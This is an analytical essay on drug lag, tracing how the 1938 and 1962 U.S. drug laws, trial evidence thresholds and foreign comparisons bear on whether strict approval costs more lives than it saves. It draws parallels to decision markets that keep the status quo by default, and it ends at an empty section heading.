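# Drug lag and what it implies for cautious decision markets

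## Drug approval and decision markets as systems that reject by default

Drug lag is how much later a useful drug reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it would have under a less demanding rule. Physicians and economists have argued about it since 1962, when the United States began to require proof that a new drug works before anyone could sell it. Critics think the delays have killed more people than the rule has saved, while defenders think the protection against useless and dangerous drugs is worth the wait. The same dispute is likely to arise outside medicine. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments adopt policies when betting markets forecast that those policies will raise national welfare, and AI systems may come to do most of the betting. A government run that way would also have to decide how much evidence is enough, and it would keep its existing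 policies whenever a proposal fell short.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without testing it. In October 1937 one firm dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful anti-infective, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. It checked the mixture's taste and color but not its safety, and reports of deaths began within days. Congress then passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it. John Swann, the agency's historian, tells the story in an FDA interview, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. But under the new law, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act on it within 60 days.

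Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she was one of seven full-time and four part-time employees who together reviewed every new drug application in the country. In September she received one for thalidomide, a sedative that a German company had introduced in 1956 and that also seemed to relieve morning sickness. She thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical data, and she sent the application back as incomplete within the 60 days. The applicant, Merrell, complained to her superior, who backed her. Early in 1961 she learned that a report in a British medical journal had linked the drug to nerve damage in the limbs, and she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Nobody yet knew about the birth defects. Late that year a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia independently traced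 clusters of children born with stunted or missing limbs to thalidomide. It caused 8,000 to 10,000 such cases worldwide, by Swann's figures, and 17 in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 he and his staff gave the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post*, and in October Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes. Companies now had to prove effectiveness as well as safety, through adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, and people in those studies had to give informed consent. The agency got 180 days to decide instead of 60, and, more important, a drug was no longer approved if the agency failed to respond. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*,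 a critique from about 1990, describes this as a switch from automatic approval unless the FDA objected to automatic disapproval unless the FDA made a positive finding. The statute, in govinfo's *New drugs*, still bars anyone from selling a new drug unless an approval is in effect.

Thalidomide is weak evidence for the 1962 law's requirement that drug makers prove efficacy, which is the main subject of the dispute over drug lag. In an essay that Econlib excerpted in December 2024, Charles Hooper and David Henderson point out that the drug did what its makers promised. It was unsafe, and the rules of 1938 already let the FDA refuse unsafe drugs, as Kelsey did. Their claim that the amendments had almost nothing to do with the tragedy is too strong, because it does support other parts of the law. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigation," and they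 gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. About ten of the 17 American cases came from that distribution, and the 1962 controls on human testing addressed this practice. The tragedy also gives some support for ending automatic approval, since under the old rule a small staff had to catch every bad application before its deadline.

### One drug from first human test to decision

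Suppose a company has a compound that protects heart muscle in animals. Before testing it in people, the company must get clearance from the FDA, which depends on the animal results, the test plan and the risk to participants. Phase 1 tests for toxicity and side effects, usually in fewer than 100 healthy people. Phase 2 compares a treatment group with a control group, using several hundred subjects in total, and gives the first real indication of whether the compound works. Phase 3 involves hundreds to thousands of patients over several years, and normally includes the pivotal trials, whose results are meant to decide approval.

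The company then files its application, which around 1990 could run to more than 100,000 pages. FDA reviewers look for substantial evidence that the drug works. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of such evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The reviewers must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

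In about 1990, the Competitive Enterprise Institute put the clinical tests at two to ten years and the FDA's review at another two to three. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the average time to bring a new drug to market "easily exceeds 7 years."

### The evidence threshold and the two errors

A trial can lead to a false approval (Type I error), which lets through a useless or harmful drug, or a false rejection (Type II error), which refuses a drug that would have done good. By convention, the evidence threshold limits a useless drug's chance of passing a trial to at most 2.5%. Designers usually aim for 80% power, which means a drug that works has an 80% chance of passing.

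Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, set out the arithmetic for the simplest case, in which *n* patients take the drug and *n* take a placebo. The test statistic is

Z = (average difference between the groups) × √(*n* / 2σ²),

where σ is the spread of individual responses. If the drug is useless, Z scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and exceeds 1.96 only 2.5% of the time, so 1.96 is the score to beat. If the drug has a true effect δ, Z scatters around δ√(*n* / 2σ²) instead. For 80% power that center has to sit at about 2.8. A drug that shifts the outcome by a fifth of σ then needs roughly 390 patients in each group, and a drug half as strong needs about 1,570. Modest effects are therefore expensive to prove, even when they are real and would help a great many people.

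With the number of patients fixed, reducing the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. For example, if the FDA tightened the threshold from 2.5% to 0.5%, power would fall from 80% to about 59%. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that a regulator could eliminate false approvals by rejecting every drug. They also call the conventional values arbitrary and trace them to quality control in manufacturing.

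The table sorts 1,000 hypothetical drugs, of which 200 work, after one trial each at the usual settings.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 200 drugs that work | 160 | 40 (false rejections) |
| 800 drugs that do not | 20 (false approvals) | 780 |

One approved drug in nine is useless here, although each useless drug had only a 2.5% chance of passing. That proportion depends heavily on how many of the candidates work. If only 50 of the 1,000 worked, the same trials would approve 40 good drugs and about 24 useless ones. The FDA warns in its 2026 draft guidance that the 2.5% threshold may be too loose for a single trial when a drug had little chance of working to begin with. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft also allows for a looser threshold where earlier knowledge favors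 the drug.

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. Prasad and Makary calculate that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. In the table, false approvals would drop from 20 to fewer than one. But a good drug would also have to succeed twice, and with 80% power in each trial, only 128 of the 200 would be approved. Companies can avoid losing those drugs by running larger trials, which cost more and probably take longer.

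The agency has been moving away from expecting two trials. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 were approved on one pivotal trial. Prasad and Makary declared one trial the default in February 2026, and the June draft also favors one. It is unclear whether this will last. Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and by July his acting successor was retreating from policies Makary had issued in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. That successor has since resigned too (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

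### Lag, loss and where the years go

The table leaves out drugs that never reach a trial. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal study, and a company that doubts it will earn that back may drop a compound that works. This is drug loss, in which a useful drug never reaches patients because the cost of meeting the rule stopped its development or submission. Researchers can look up the date a lag ended, but a lost drug has no such date and often no name, so economists have to infer losses from the number of new drugs that appear. They attribute part of the fall in that number after 1962 to the amendments, though the FDA's defenders dispute how much.

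Drug lag has two components that people often conflate, the years of testing before an application and the time the agency takes to review it. *Deadly Overcaution* gives figures for both. Average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to thirty in 1967 and was over 32 months at the end of the 1980s. Total development time rose from between four and six years in the early 1960s to about ten. Slower review can explain roughly two of the added years at most, and the rest went into testing. *Deadly Overcaution* concedes that the FDA isn't responsible for all of that testing, because companies would run many of the trials anyway.

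The final review of a drug can be fast even when the whole process is slow, as happened with valproate sodium, an epilepsy drug. Doctors abroad had used it for several years, and already preferred it for some types of epilepsy, when its sponsor asked the FDA in December 1974 for permission to test it. The FDA did not refer it to an advisory committee until October 1977. The last steps then went quickly under heavy publicity, and the FDA approved the drug in 1978. Review speed is also an incomplete measure of delay under the user-fee acts. These laws, passed from 1992 on, have companies pay fees and the FDA commit itself to review deadlines, but the deadlines do not shorten the trials.

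### How a decision market works

A decision market is a pair of markets that forecast the same outcome, one assuming that a proposal goes ahead and the other assuming that it does not. *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of a government using forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP) in ten years to decide whether to bail out the banks. Traders can buy or sell a "yes" token, which will pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP if the bailout happens, and a "no" token, which will pay at the same rate if it does not. Over two weeks, "yes" trades at an average of $24.94 and "no" at $26.20. The traders collectively expect the bailout to leave GDP $1.26 trillion lower, so the government rejects it. The operator reverses every trade in "yes" tokens, and "no" tokens pay out ten years later.

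The prices are conditional because trades are reversed if the bailout never happens. Someone who buys "yes" gets the money back in that case, so they need to think only about the world in which the bailout happens. The operator uses an average price because a manipulator must then hold the price away from its proper level for days, while other traders profit by betting against the distortion. In futarchy, Hanson's full scheme, voters choose a measure of welfare to replace the GDP used in this example, and decision markets choose the policies.

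A decision market can also require a margin, the amount by which predicted welfare with the proposal must exceed predicted welfare without it. If "yes" had averaged $26.30, for a predicted gain of $100 billion, and the government had required a gain of $200 billion, the bailout would have been rejected even though the market expected it to help. Under this status-quo default, nothing changes unless a proposal clears the margin.

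A margin guards against forecast noise, the spread of a forecast around the true effect of a policy. Buterin reports the objection that a single policy moves a national total far less than everything else does. In his example, an analyst can predict a company's share price only to within $2.50 either way, while the chief executive contributes about eight cents to that price. If market prices imply a contribution of 30 cents, the analyst has no safe way to profit from the mistake. The analyst would have to sell shares on the condition that the executive stays and buy them on the condition that the executive leaves. The executive will probably stay, in which case the operator cancels the purchases and the analyst is left with a plain bet against the company. Errors in the gap between the two prices may therefore persist, and Buterin concludes that futarchy suits large decisions better than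 small ones.

A margin filters out noise much as the evidence threshold does in a drug trial. If the market's estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a $200 billion margin lets a useless policy through about 2.3% of the time, close to the conventional rate for drug trials. It also blocks a policy that is truly worth $100 billion about five times in six.

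Drug approval and cautious decision markets both reject by default, and in both the harm of rejecting is hard to see, so drug approval is a natural place to study what such a rule does over decades. Patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug seldom know it exists. When a decision market rejects a proposal, the operator cancels the bets on it, and nobody finds out what the proposal would have done. With drugs, though, other countries often decided differently, and researchers can compare the results.

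## The case that strict approval costs more lives than it saves

Critics of strict approval rely heavily on those foreign comparisons. Their argument has four premises:

1. Since 1962, useful drugs have often reached Americans years after they reached patients abroad, and some have never arrived.
2. Patients died during the delay who would have lived with the drug.
3. The rules stopped few dangerous drugs in return.
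4. Congress and the press blame officials when an approved drug injures people, but hardly ever when people die waiting for one.

The critics conclude that the FDA demands more evidence than patients would choose to wait for, and that looser rules would save lives on balance.

These authors argue for a position, and several wrote for free-market institutes. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, was an adjunct scholar of the American Enterprise Institute, which published his *More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979). The Cato Institute published Dale Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), and the Independent Institute published Alexander Tabarrok's *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000).

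### American and British drugs compared

Wardell compared the United States with Britain because the two had similar medical standards and both developed many new drugs. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) reported that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. His 1979 article extended the comparison to March of that year in nine areas of medicine. The ratio was still three or four to one, and among the drugs that both countries adopted, about twice as many came to Britain first. The United States was the 51st country to approve rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the 39th to get cephalexin, an antibiotic that an American company had developed. From 1963 to 1973, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure, while new ones continued to become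 available in Britain.

Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries, because a longer list of drugs does not necessarily make patients healthier. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that British doctors thought the drugs important, and that most American doctors had not heard of them but those who had generally wanted them.

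In 1973, FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee that Americans lacked no significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. A year later Richard Crout, the head of the agency's drug bureau, modified that statement, saying that some of the missing drugs were safer, more convenient and somewhat more effective. His admission is good evidence that the lag was real because it came from the agency itself, but the gains he described could be much smaller than the critics' death tolls imply.

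The 1962 law's share of the lag is less clear. FDA staff told Seidman that one reviewer, who distrusted what drug companies told him, had been able to block cardiovascular drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Managers then reorganized the work, and by 1974, with the law unchanged, Wardell was testifying that the FDA had improved markedly. But better management did not end the lag. *The drug lag*, a later comparison covering 1977 to 1987, still found Britain 3.2 years ahead on cardiovascular drugs, though its lead in exclusive drugs had shrunk to 70 against 54 for the United States.

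### Practolol

Wardell's most striking example was practolol, a beta-blocker. Beta-blockers reduce the heart's workload, and doctors use them for angina, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. In 1979 Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in patients who had already had a heart attack. The British company ICI began selling it as Eraldin in June 1970. Unlike propranolol, the first beta-blocker on the market, practolol suited heart patients who also had asthma or bronchitis.

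By 1979, though, Britain had taken practolol out of ordinary use. Hansard (1976), the record of parliamentary debates, lists the steps. In June 1974 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* described patients with inflamed eyes and rashes who seemed to have only the drug in common. That December, doctors linked it to a form of peritonitis in which layers of the abdominal lining fuse together, and 12 patients died after surgery for the condition. In July 1975 ICI and the government's Committee on Safety of Medicines stopped pharmacy sales and limited the drug to emergency use in hospitals. *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) described 27 patients with damaged eyes, three of whom had profound loss of vision. By February 1981 the committee had received about 2,450 reports of suspected reactions, 40 of them referring to deaths (Hansard, 1981). Some of those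 reports described coincidences, and other reactions probably went unreported. By then ICI had paid compensation in about 1,300 cases.

Wardell knew about the toxicity when he made his estimate, and considered it small and controllable next to the benefit. The main trial partly supports him. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) followed 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks, and significantly fewer died on practolol than on the comparison treatment. The investigators had planned for 4,000 patients but stopped early because of adverse reactions. Nearly all the reduction in deaths occurred in patients whose attack had damaged the front of the heart. The investigators thought other beta-blockers would probably work as well, and recommended using one of those instead.

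The review *beta Blockade after myocardial infarction* pooled trials of many beta-blockers and found that treating 42 patients for two years prevents one death. By a rough calculation, saving 10,000 lives a year would therefore require about 840,000 Americans to be taking the drug at any time. By one estimate in the 1976 debate, more than 250,000 people had used practolol for at least a year, so the 2,450 reports amount to roughly one for every hundred users. At the same rate, 840,000 Americans would have produced about 8,200 reports of reactions and 130 reports of deaths. Even if the true number of deaths were ten times higher, practolol would have saved many more heart attack survivors than it killed. But approval would also have exposed people with angina or high blood pressure, many of whom had less to gain. And comparing practolol with no treatment overstates its benefit if a safer beta-blocker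 could have worked as well.

Practolol is a poor example for the critics to lead with. Klein and Tabarrok repeat the figure of 10,000 lives a year in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* without mentioning the injuries the drug caused. An American who took practolol in 1972 because of that figure would have run a serious risk that nobody could yet describe.

The FDA's defenders cannot claim much credit for keeping practolol from harming Americans either. ICI had tested the drug in animals and patients before selling it, and a further long-term animal study that was running when the reactions emerged showed none of them. The minister who answered the 1976 debate said that finding such reactions in advance would take trials with many thousands of patients, and that the resulting delay could itself harm people. Gieringer notes that nobody ever submitted the drug to the FDA, so the agency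 never rejected it. Waiting protected Americans because British patients took the drug first, and that benefit depends on other countries not waiting.

Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, draw a lesson more favorable to regulation. They argue that British regulators trusted the industry too much, approved drugs despite known doubts about their safety, were slow to issue warnings, and wanted certainty before withdrawing a product. Most of these criticisms concern regulators' conduct after approval, so they make a clearer case for closer monitoring than for longer trials.

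### Whether other beta-blockers rescue the argument

Evidence from other beta-blockers still supports the medical claim. *One year's treatment with propranolol after myocardial infarction*, a Norwegian trial, found a reduction in sudden deaths comparable to those with practolol, timolol and alprenolol, which suggests that the whole class has this benefit. In the pooled trials, long-term treatment reduced the odds of death by 23%. Sweden, whose regulators Wardell considered stringent, had approved alprenolol for heart attack survivors about three years before he wrote.

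The number of deaths caused by the FDA's delay is much harder to estimate. The agency approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Britain, but only for limited uses. In *Drug Lag*, Henninger attributes the wait for beta-blockers after heart attacks mainly to a fear that long-term use might cause tumors, which led the FDA to order long animal studies. In November 1981 the agency approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The trial that supported the decision had been published seven months earlier, and Gieringer calculates that this delay caused about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He also cites Wardell's later observation that clinical evidence for beta-blockers already existed in 1974. Counting from that year raises the total to between 45,000 and 70,000.

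The toll therefore varies by a factor of twelve depending on when the evidence became good enough to act on, which is what the two sides disagree about. Starting in 1974 seems too early, because the large practolol trial didn't come out until September 1975, and a regulator who acted on it would have had to approve a different drug by analogy. But six more years is a long time to wait once a trial of that size has shown fewer deaths.

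Both totals also assume that doctors would have prescribed the drug widely as soon as they could. But the review of pooled trials found that doctors were still underusing beta-blockers in heart attack survivors long after approval. American pharmacies had stocked propranolol since 1968, and Gieringer concedes in a footnote that doctors were free to give it to these patients. He explains that doctors usually hesitate to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes.

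### Gieringer's count of lives

Sam Peltzman's 1973 study valued the effects of the 1962 law mainly in money, and Gieringer wanted to compare lives instead. He took 11 causes of death, including stroke, pneumonia and polio, and estimated how much of the fall in each between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. For high blood pressure and stroke, he could check his estimates against surveys of drug use. His other estimates were best guesses based on death statistics and conversations with medical experts.

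Together, these estimates imply that by 1977 new drugs had lowered the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people. In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 fewer deaths a year. If every drug had arrived one year later, the country would have lost about one year of that gain over the 27 years, or 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, whose main drugs predate 1950, reduces this to between 32,000 and 65,000. Gieringer then scaled the figures to the FDA's reported approval times for important drugs, which ranged from 8 to 19 months, and got 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade.

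To estimate the lives saved by caution, Gieringer listed the new-drug accidents since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people anywhere in the world. Thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler, and clioquinol account for most of the victims. The inhaler killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and clioquinol, a diarrhea medicine, left thousands of Japanese users with nerve damage. Of the three, the FDA had held back only thalidomide. Gieringer thought that an FDA-style review could probably have prevented the clioquinol injuries but not the inhaler deaths. He credited American regulation with avoiding about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, most of them injuries.

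The table changes one of his assumptions about delay at a time.

| Assumption | Lives lost to delay per decade |
|---|---|
| Gieringer's own | 21,000–120,000 |
| Delay is only the 6 to 18 months by which most foreign agencies were faster | 16,000–113,000 |
| Half of the gains from blood pressure and stroke treatment depended on the approval date | 12,000–77,000 |
| None of those gains depended on the approval date | 2,000–35,000 |

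The change in the second row corrects a mismatch. Gieringer measured the FDA's benefits against foreign regulation but its costs against no review time at all. A government audit had found that four of the five foreign countries it examined approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the FDA. Using that gap to measure the costs barely changes the result.

Treating blood pressure matters far more, because high blood pressure and stroke account for about three-quarters of the estimated gains. In the early 1960s only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, although the drugs had been available since the 1950s. The share rose to 45% or more after a national education campaign in the 1970s. Earlier approval would have done little for patients whose doctors would not have treated them before the campaign. Gieringer acknowledges the problem, though he suspects the FDA made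 it worse by approving the drugs only for severe cases. If approval dates made no difference to these patients, delay could have caused either more or fewer deaths than caution prevented.

His total estimates how many lives would be lost to a delay of 8 to 19 months if new drugs kept arriving at the same pace as in the past and did as much good. It is not a count of people who died because of the 1962 law, since most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when approval was fairly quick. Klein and Tabarrok cite him for a loss of life "in the hundreds of thousands," but his figures reach that only if losses near the top of his range continue for about two decades.

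Gieringer probably undercounted the harm that regulation prevents, because he estimated it from reports of drug accidents. Those reports would not reveal that a medicine slightly raises the risk of an ordinary heart attack, whereas the national death statistics he used to estimate the benefit of earlier approval can reflect a small benefit spread over millions of people. Counting life-years instead of deaths would narrow the gap between the two estimates further, since stroke mostly kills old people and thalidomide injured babies. However, he also left out all drug loss and the disabling strokes that earlier treatment would have prevented, which would widen the gap.

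Klein and Tabarrok also cite a 1995 study as evidence that stricter approval brought little safety. It found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of about 3% of approved drugs in the United States, 3% in Spain and 4% in Britain, which makes it unlikely that the faster countries were approving large numbers of dangerous drugs. But Britain approved more drugs in total, so more drugs that were later withdrawn reached its patients, and the percentages don't show how many people each drug hurt before it was withdrawn.

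### Officials' incentives and unseen victims

Critics attribute excessive caution to how officials get blamed. If a new drug kills a child, reporters can interview the parents and Congress can question the person who approved it, but the victims of delay are unseen and don't attract that attention. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that false approvals tend to get corrected because the injuries lead to complaints and lawsuits, while false rejections produce no such signal and can last for years.

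Two former FDA officials have described this firsthand. Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, recalls that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

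The exceptions fit the explanation too. People with AIDS were organized and visible, and in October 1988 a large group of activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters. Henninger credits such pressure with a major reassessment of how the country approved drugs. The FDA cleared AZT, an early AIDS drug, within two years of the discovery that it worked against the virus. In 1970 the FDA had released L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, before the usual large trials, and Wardell reports that congressmen with the disease were urging the agency to act.

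But officials also face pressure to approve. Seidman describes a federal investigation that found FDA managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers who were hostile to drug companies. The investigators concluded that senior officials sincerely wanted to approve drugs more readily, and did not think the industry had dictated the managers' conduct. Even where blame pushes officials toward rejection, we don't know how strongly, and it might only move an agency that started out too lenient to roughly the right level. To show that the rule is stricter than patients would choose, we need some measure of what patients want. Tabarrok looks for one in Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations of the best evidence threshold.

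### Off-label prescribing

Klein and Tabarrok argue that Americans already take some drugs without the FDA requiring proof that they work for the prescribed use. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may legally prescribe it for any other, which is called off-label use. Amoxicillin, for example, is approved for respiratory infections, but doctors also use it against stomach ulcers. It has never gone through FDA efficacy trials for ulcers and probably never will, because the basic patent has expired and no company would recover the cost of the trials. Most hospital patients receive at least one drug off-label.

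Off-label uses are, in effect, regulated under the safety-only rules of 1938. Klein and Tabarrok reason that if doctors could not judge efficacy without the FDA, off-label prescribing should be a disaster, yet nobody proposes to ban it. Doctors rely on journals, colleagues and reference books. The economist Howard Beales found that one standard reference listed off-label uses an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognized them. Klein and Tabarrok therefore think it is inconsistent to allow off-label prescribing while requiring proof of efficacy for a drug's first use, and they would drop that requirement.

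The best reply is that off-label medicine depends on the approval system it is supposed to replace. By the time a doctor tries an approved drug for a new purpose, the company has usually paid for large trials that established a workable dose, revealed the common side effects and showed that the drug does something useful in people. Without an efficacy requirement, many drugs would arrive with much less evidence. It is therefore reasonable to demand proof once, when the company has the most to gain from supplying it, but not for every later use. Beales's figure also covers only uses that the FDA eventually recognized, so it leaves out the ones that turned out to be worthless.

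Doctors are also less able to judge drugs for themselves than the argument requires. Seidman points out that a doctor cannot learn much from a few dozen patients without a controlled experiment, cannot read all the literature, and relies heavily on information from manufacturers. In Latin America, where the rules were looser, the same companies generally made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed fewer hazards.

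Beta-blockers create a further difficulty for critics who argue both that off-label prescribing works well and that the late approval of timolol caused tens of thousands of deaths. American doctors could have given propranolol to heart attack survivors throughout the 1970s, so the delay could have caused that many deaths only if doctors were making poor use of a drug they already had.

Klein and Tabarrok can answer that the FDA restricted what companies could tell doctors about unapproved uses. They give the example of aspirin, which anyone could buy but manufacturers could not advertise for heart attacks until the FDA agreed. When it did, the cardiologist Carl Pepine estimated that the change might save as many as 10,000 lives a year. This is a fair point against the advertising rules, and a government could relax them without dropping the requirement to prove efficacy. But if official recognition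 changes doctors' behavior that much, some of its value comes from the trials that made doctors trust it.

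## The case that strict approval earns its cost

Defenders of strict approval regard the trials it requires as its main benefit. In their view, the FDA makes companies find out whether their drugs work and gives doctors a reason to trust the results. They also point out that many drugs sold before 1962 had little evidence to support them, and that a drug can make medical sense and still kill patients.

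### Who would pay for the trials

*The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (Eisenberg, 2007) treats drug regulation as a way to get information produced, whereas most accounts treat it as a way to keep unsafe products off the market. The law professor Amy Kapczynski develops the argument in *Dangerous Times* (2018), explaining that a large trial costs millions of dollars but anyone can use the results once they are known, so an unregulated market will produce too few trials. Patents solve half of this problem, because a company with the exclusive right to sell a drug keeps the profit from favorable results and so has a reason to pay for a trial that might produce them.

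Nobody has the same incentive to pay for evidence that a drug is useless as for evidence that it works. The maker would lose sales, and a rival who proved the drug useless would share the benefit with every other rival. A patent on the finding wouldn't help, because no one can charge people for deciding not to take a drug. The ban on unapproved sales gives the maker a reason to run a trial that might show its drug doesn't work, because it can't earn anything from the drug until it has run one.

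The law lets doctors prescribe drugs off-label but stops companies from promoting those uses. This would be an odd way to protect patients, who can still get the drugs, but it pushes companies to run trials, which individual doctors generally cannot do. The FDA treats unapproved drugs similarly. From 2012 to 2015, it allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests to give them to patients outside trials, but companies still could not market them to those patients.

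Phenylephrine, an over-the-counter decongestant, shows what can happen without that pressure. In *The Reason for the Sneezing*, Hall (2025) describes it as entirely ineffective when swallowed and says the biggest obstacle to removing such drugs is that nobody has had an incentive to run the studies that would prove they don't work.

Even when companies run trials, doctors may not hear about the failures. Kapczynski cites a 2008 comparison of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared as successes. Of the 24 trials that the FDA judged negative, 16 never appeared in print and five appeared as positive.

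Those figures also count against a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who would end the FDA's power to ban drugs and have the agency compete with private certifiers. A private certifier has no right to see unpublished results. Reviewers from Cochrane, a nonprofit that pools medical trials, needed four years and a medical journal's public campaign to get all the data on the flu drug Tamiflu from its maker. They then reversed their earlier, largely favorable conclusion.

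But the FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials, and doctors reading the journals still got the wrong impression. Eisenberg criticizes the agency for keeping trial data secret. If only the regulator sees the evidence, patients benefit from it only through the decision to approve or refuse. Strict approval can also fail to produce the evidence that matters most. For example, Merck ran no approval study designed to measure the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx.

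A more basic objection is that the argument for strict approval shows only that a free market would produce too little evidence, not how much evidence regulators should require. A rule requiring trials half as large would also make companies run trials. An essay from the Hoover Institution says regulators should ask whether the information they want is worth the money and the delay. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that the estimated cost of bringing a new drug to market rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion in 2005. That figure includes failed drugs and the cost of tying up capital, so regulation accounts for only part of it.

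The rule also works only where a company can earn back the cost of the trials. Eisenberg uses this to explain why the FDA demands much less evidence for dietary supplements. Supplements are natural products that companies can seldom patent, so requiring trials might drive them off the market without producing any data. Off-patent drugs have the same problem, which is why nobody has run FDA efficacy trials of amoxicillin for ulcers.

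### Telling good drugs from bad

Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, uses the story of the Carbolic Smoke Ball to show what a drug market looks like when buyers cannot judge what they buy. In 1891 the maker of the ball, a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes, promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it as directed. A Mrs. Carlill used it, caught influenza, sued and won. The maker responded by doubling the reward and claiming the ball would cure 18 more ailments.

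The theory comes from the economist George Akerlof, whose example was used cars. Suppose patients would pay $100 for a drug that works and nothing for one that doesn't, and a working drug costs $60 per patient to develop and make. If half the drugs on sale work and nobody can tell which, a patient will pay at most $50. Companies with working drugs lose money and leave the market, which lowers the share of drugs that work and pushes the price down further. Eventually only cheap, useless products remain. If a trusted body can identify the working drugs, patients will pay up to $100 for them and their makers can stay in business.

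Katz therefore sees approval as partly a service to drug companies, one they might otherwise have to set up themselves. On this view, even the FDA's excessive caution has some value, because passing a harder test is more convincing.

Drugs are especially prone to this problem because patients often cannot judge them even after taking them. Lawsuits are an imperfect remedy, since courts also have trouble telling whether a drug helped. Individual doctors see too few cases to judge reliably, but the American Medical Association tried certifying drugs itself. In 1905 it set up a council to test medicines and decided to keep advertisements for worthless ones out of its journal, but it dropped the advertising ban within a year. It started a similar program in 1929 and abandoned it in the mid-1950s, according to one historian mainly because it needed the advertising money.

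The FDA has been better at keeping the public's trust. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), traces much of its influence to its reputation, and Kapczynski quotes his view that no other regulator affects international drug policy as much. In a survey in 2000, more than 80% of Americans viewed the FDA favorably, over twice the share for the government as a whole, though Katz notes that trust later declined.

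Peltzman considered this argument in a footnote to his 1973 study and rejected it. He reasoned that if certification were worth more to buyers than it cost companies, the number of new drugs should have risen after 1962, but it fell. Seidman reports that Peltzman also found that doctors' initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before, whereas a trusted seal of approval should have raised it.

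Katz's first partial answer is that thalidomide made doctors and patients wary of new drugs in the same years, which could have hidden any gain in confidence. The second is that the number of approvals later recovered, rising 35% in the 1980s to 18.5 a year and another 48% in the 1990s to 27.4. But genetic engineering and other advances in biology also arrived in those decades, and Katz concedes that one cannot tell from the timing what regulation contributed.

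The lemons problem also calls only for a reliable label, which is less restrictive than a ban on unapproved drugs. Katz admits that compulsory approval may be an excessive solution, because even a bad used car suits some buyers at the right price. Someone with no other treatment might reasonably take a drug that fails in the average patient. Defenders of a ban have to return to Kapczynski's argument that companies would not provide balanced evidence if they could sell without it.

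### What the review of older drugs found

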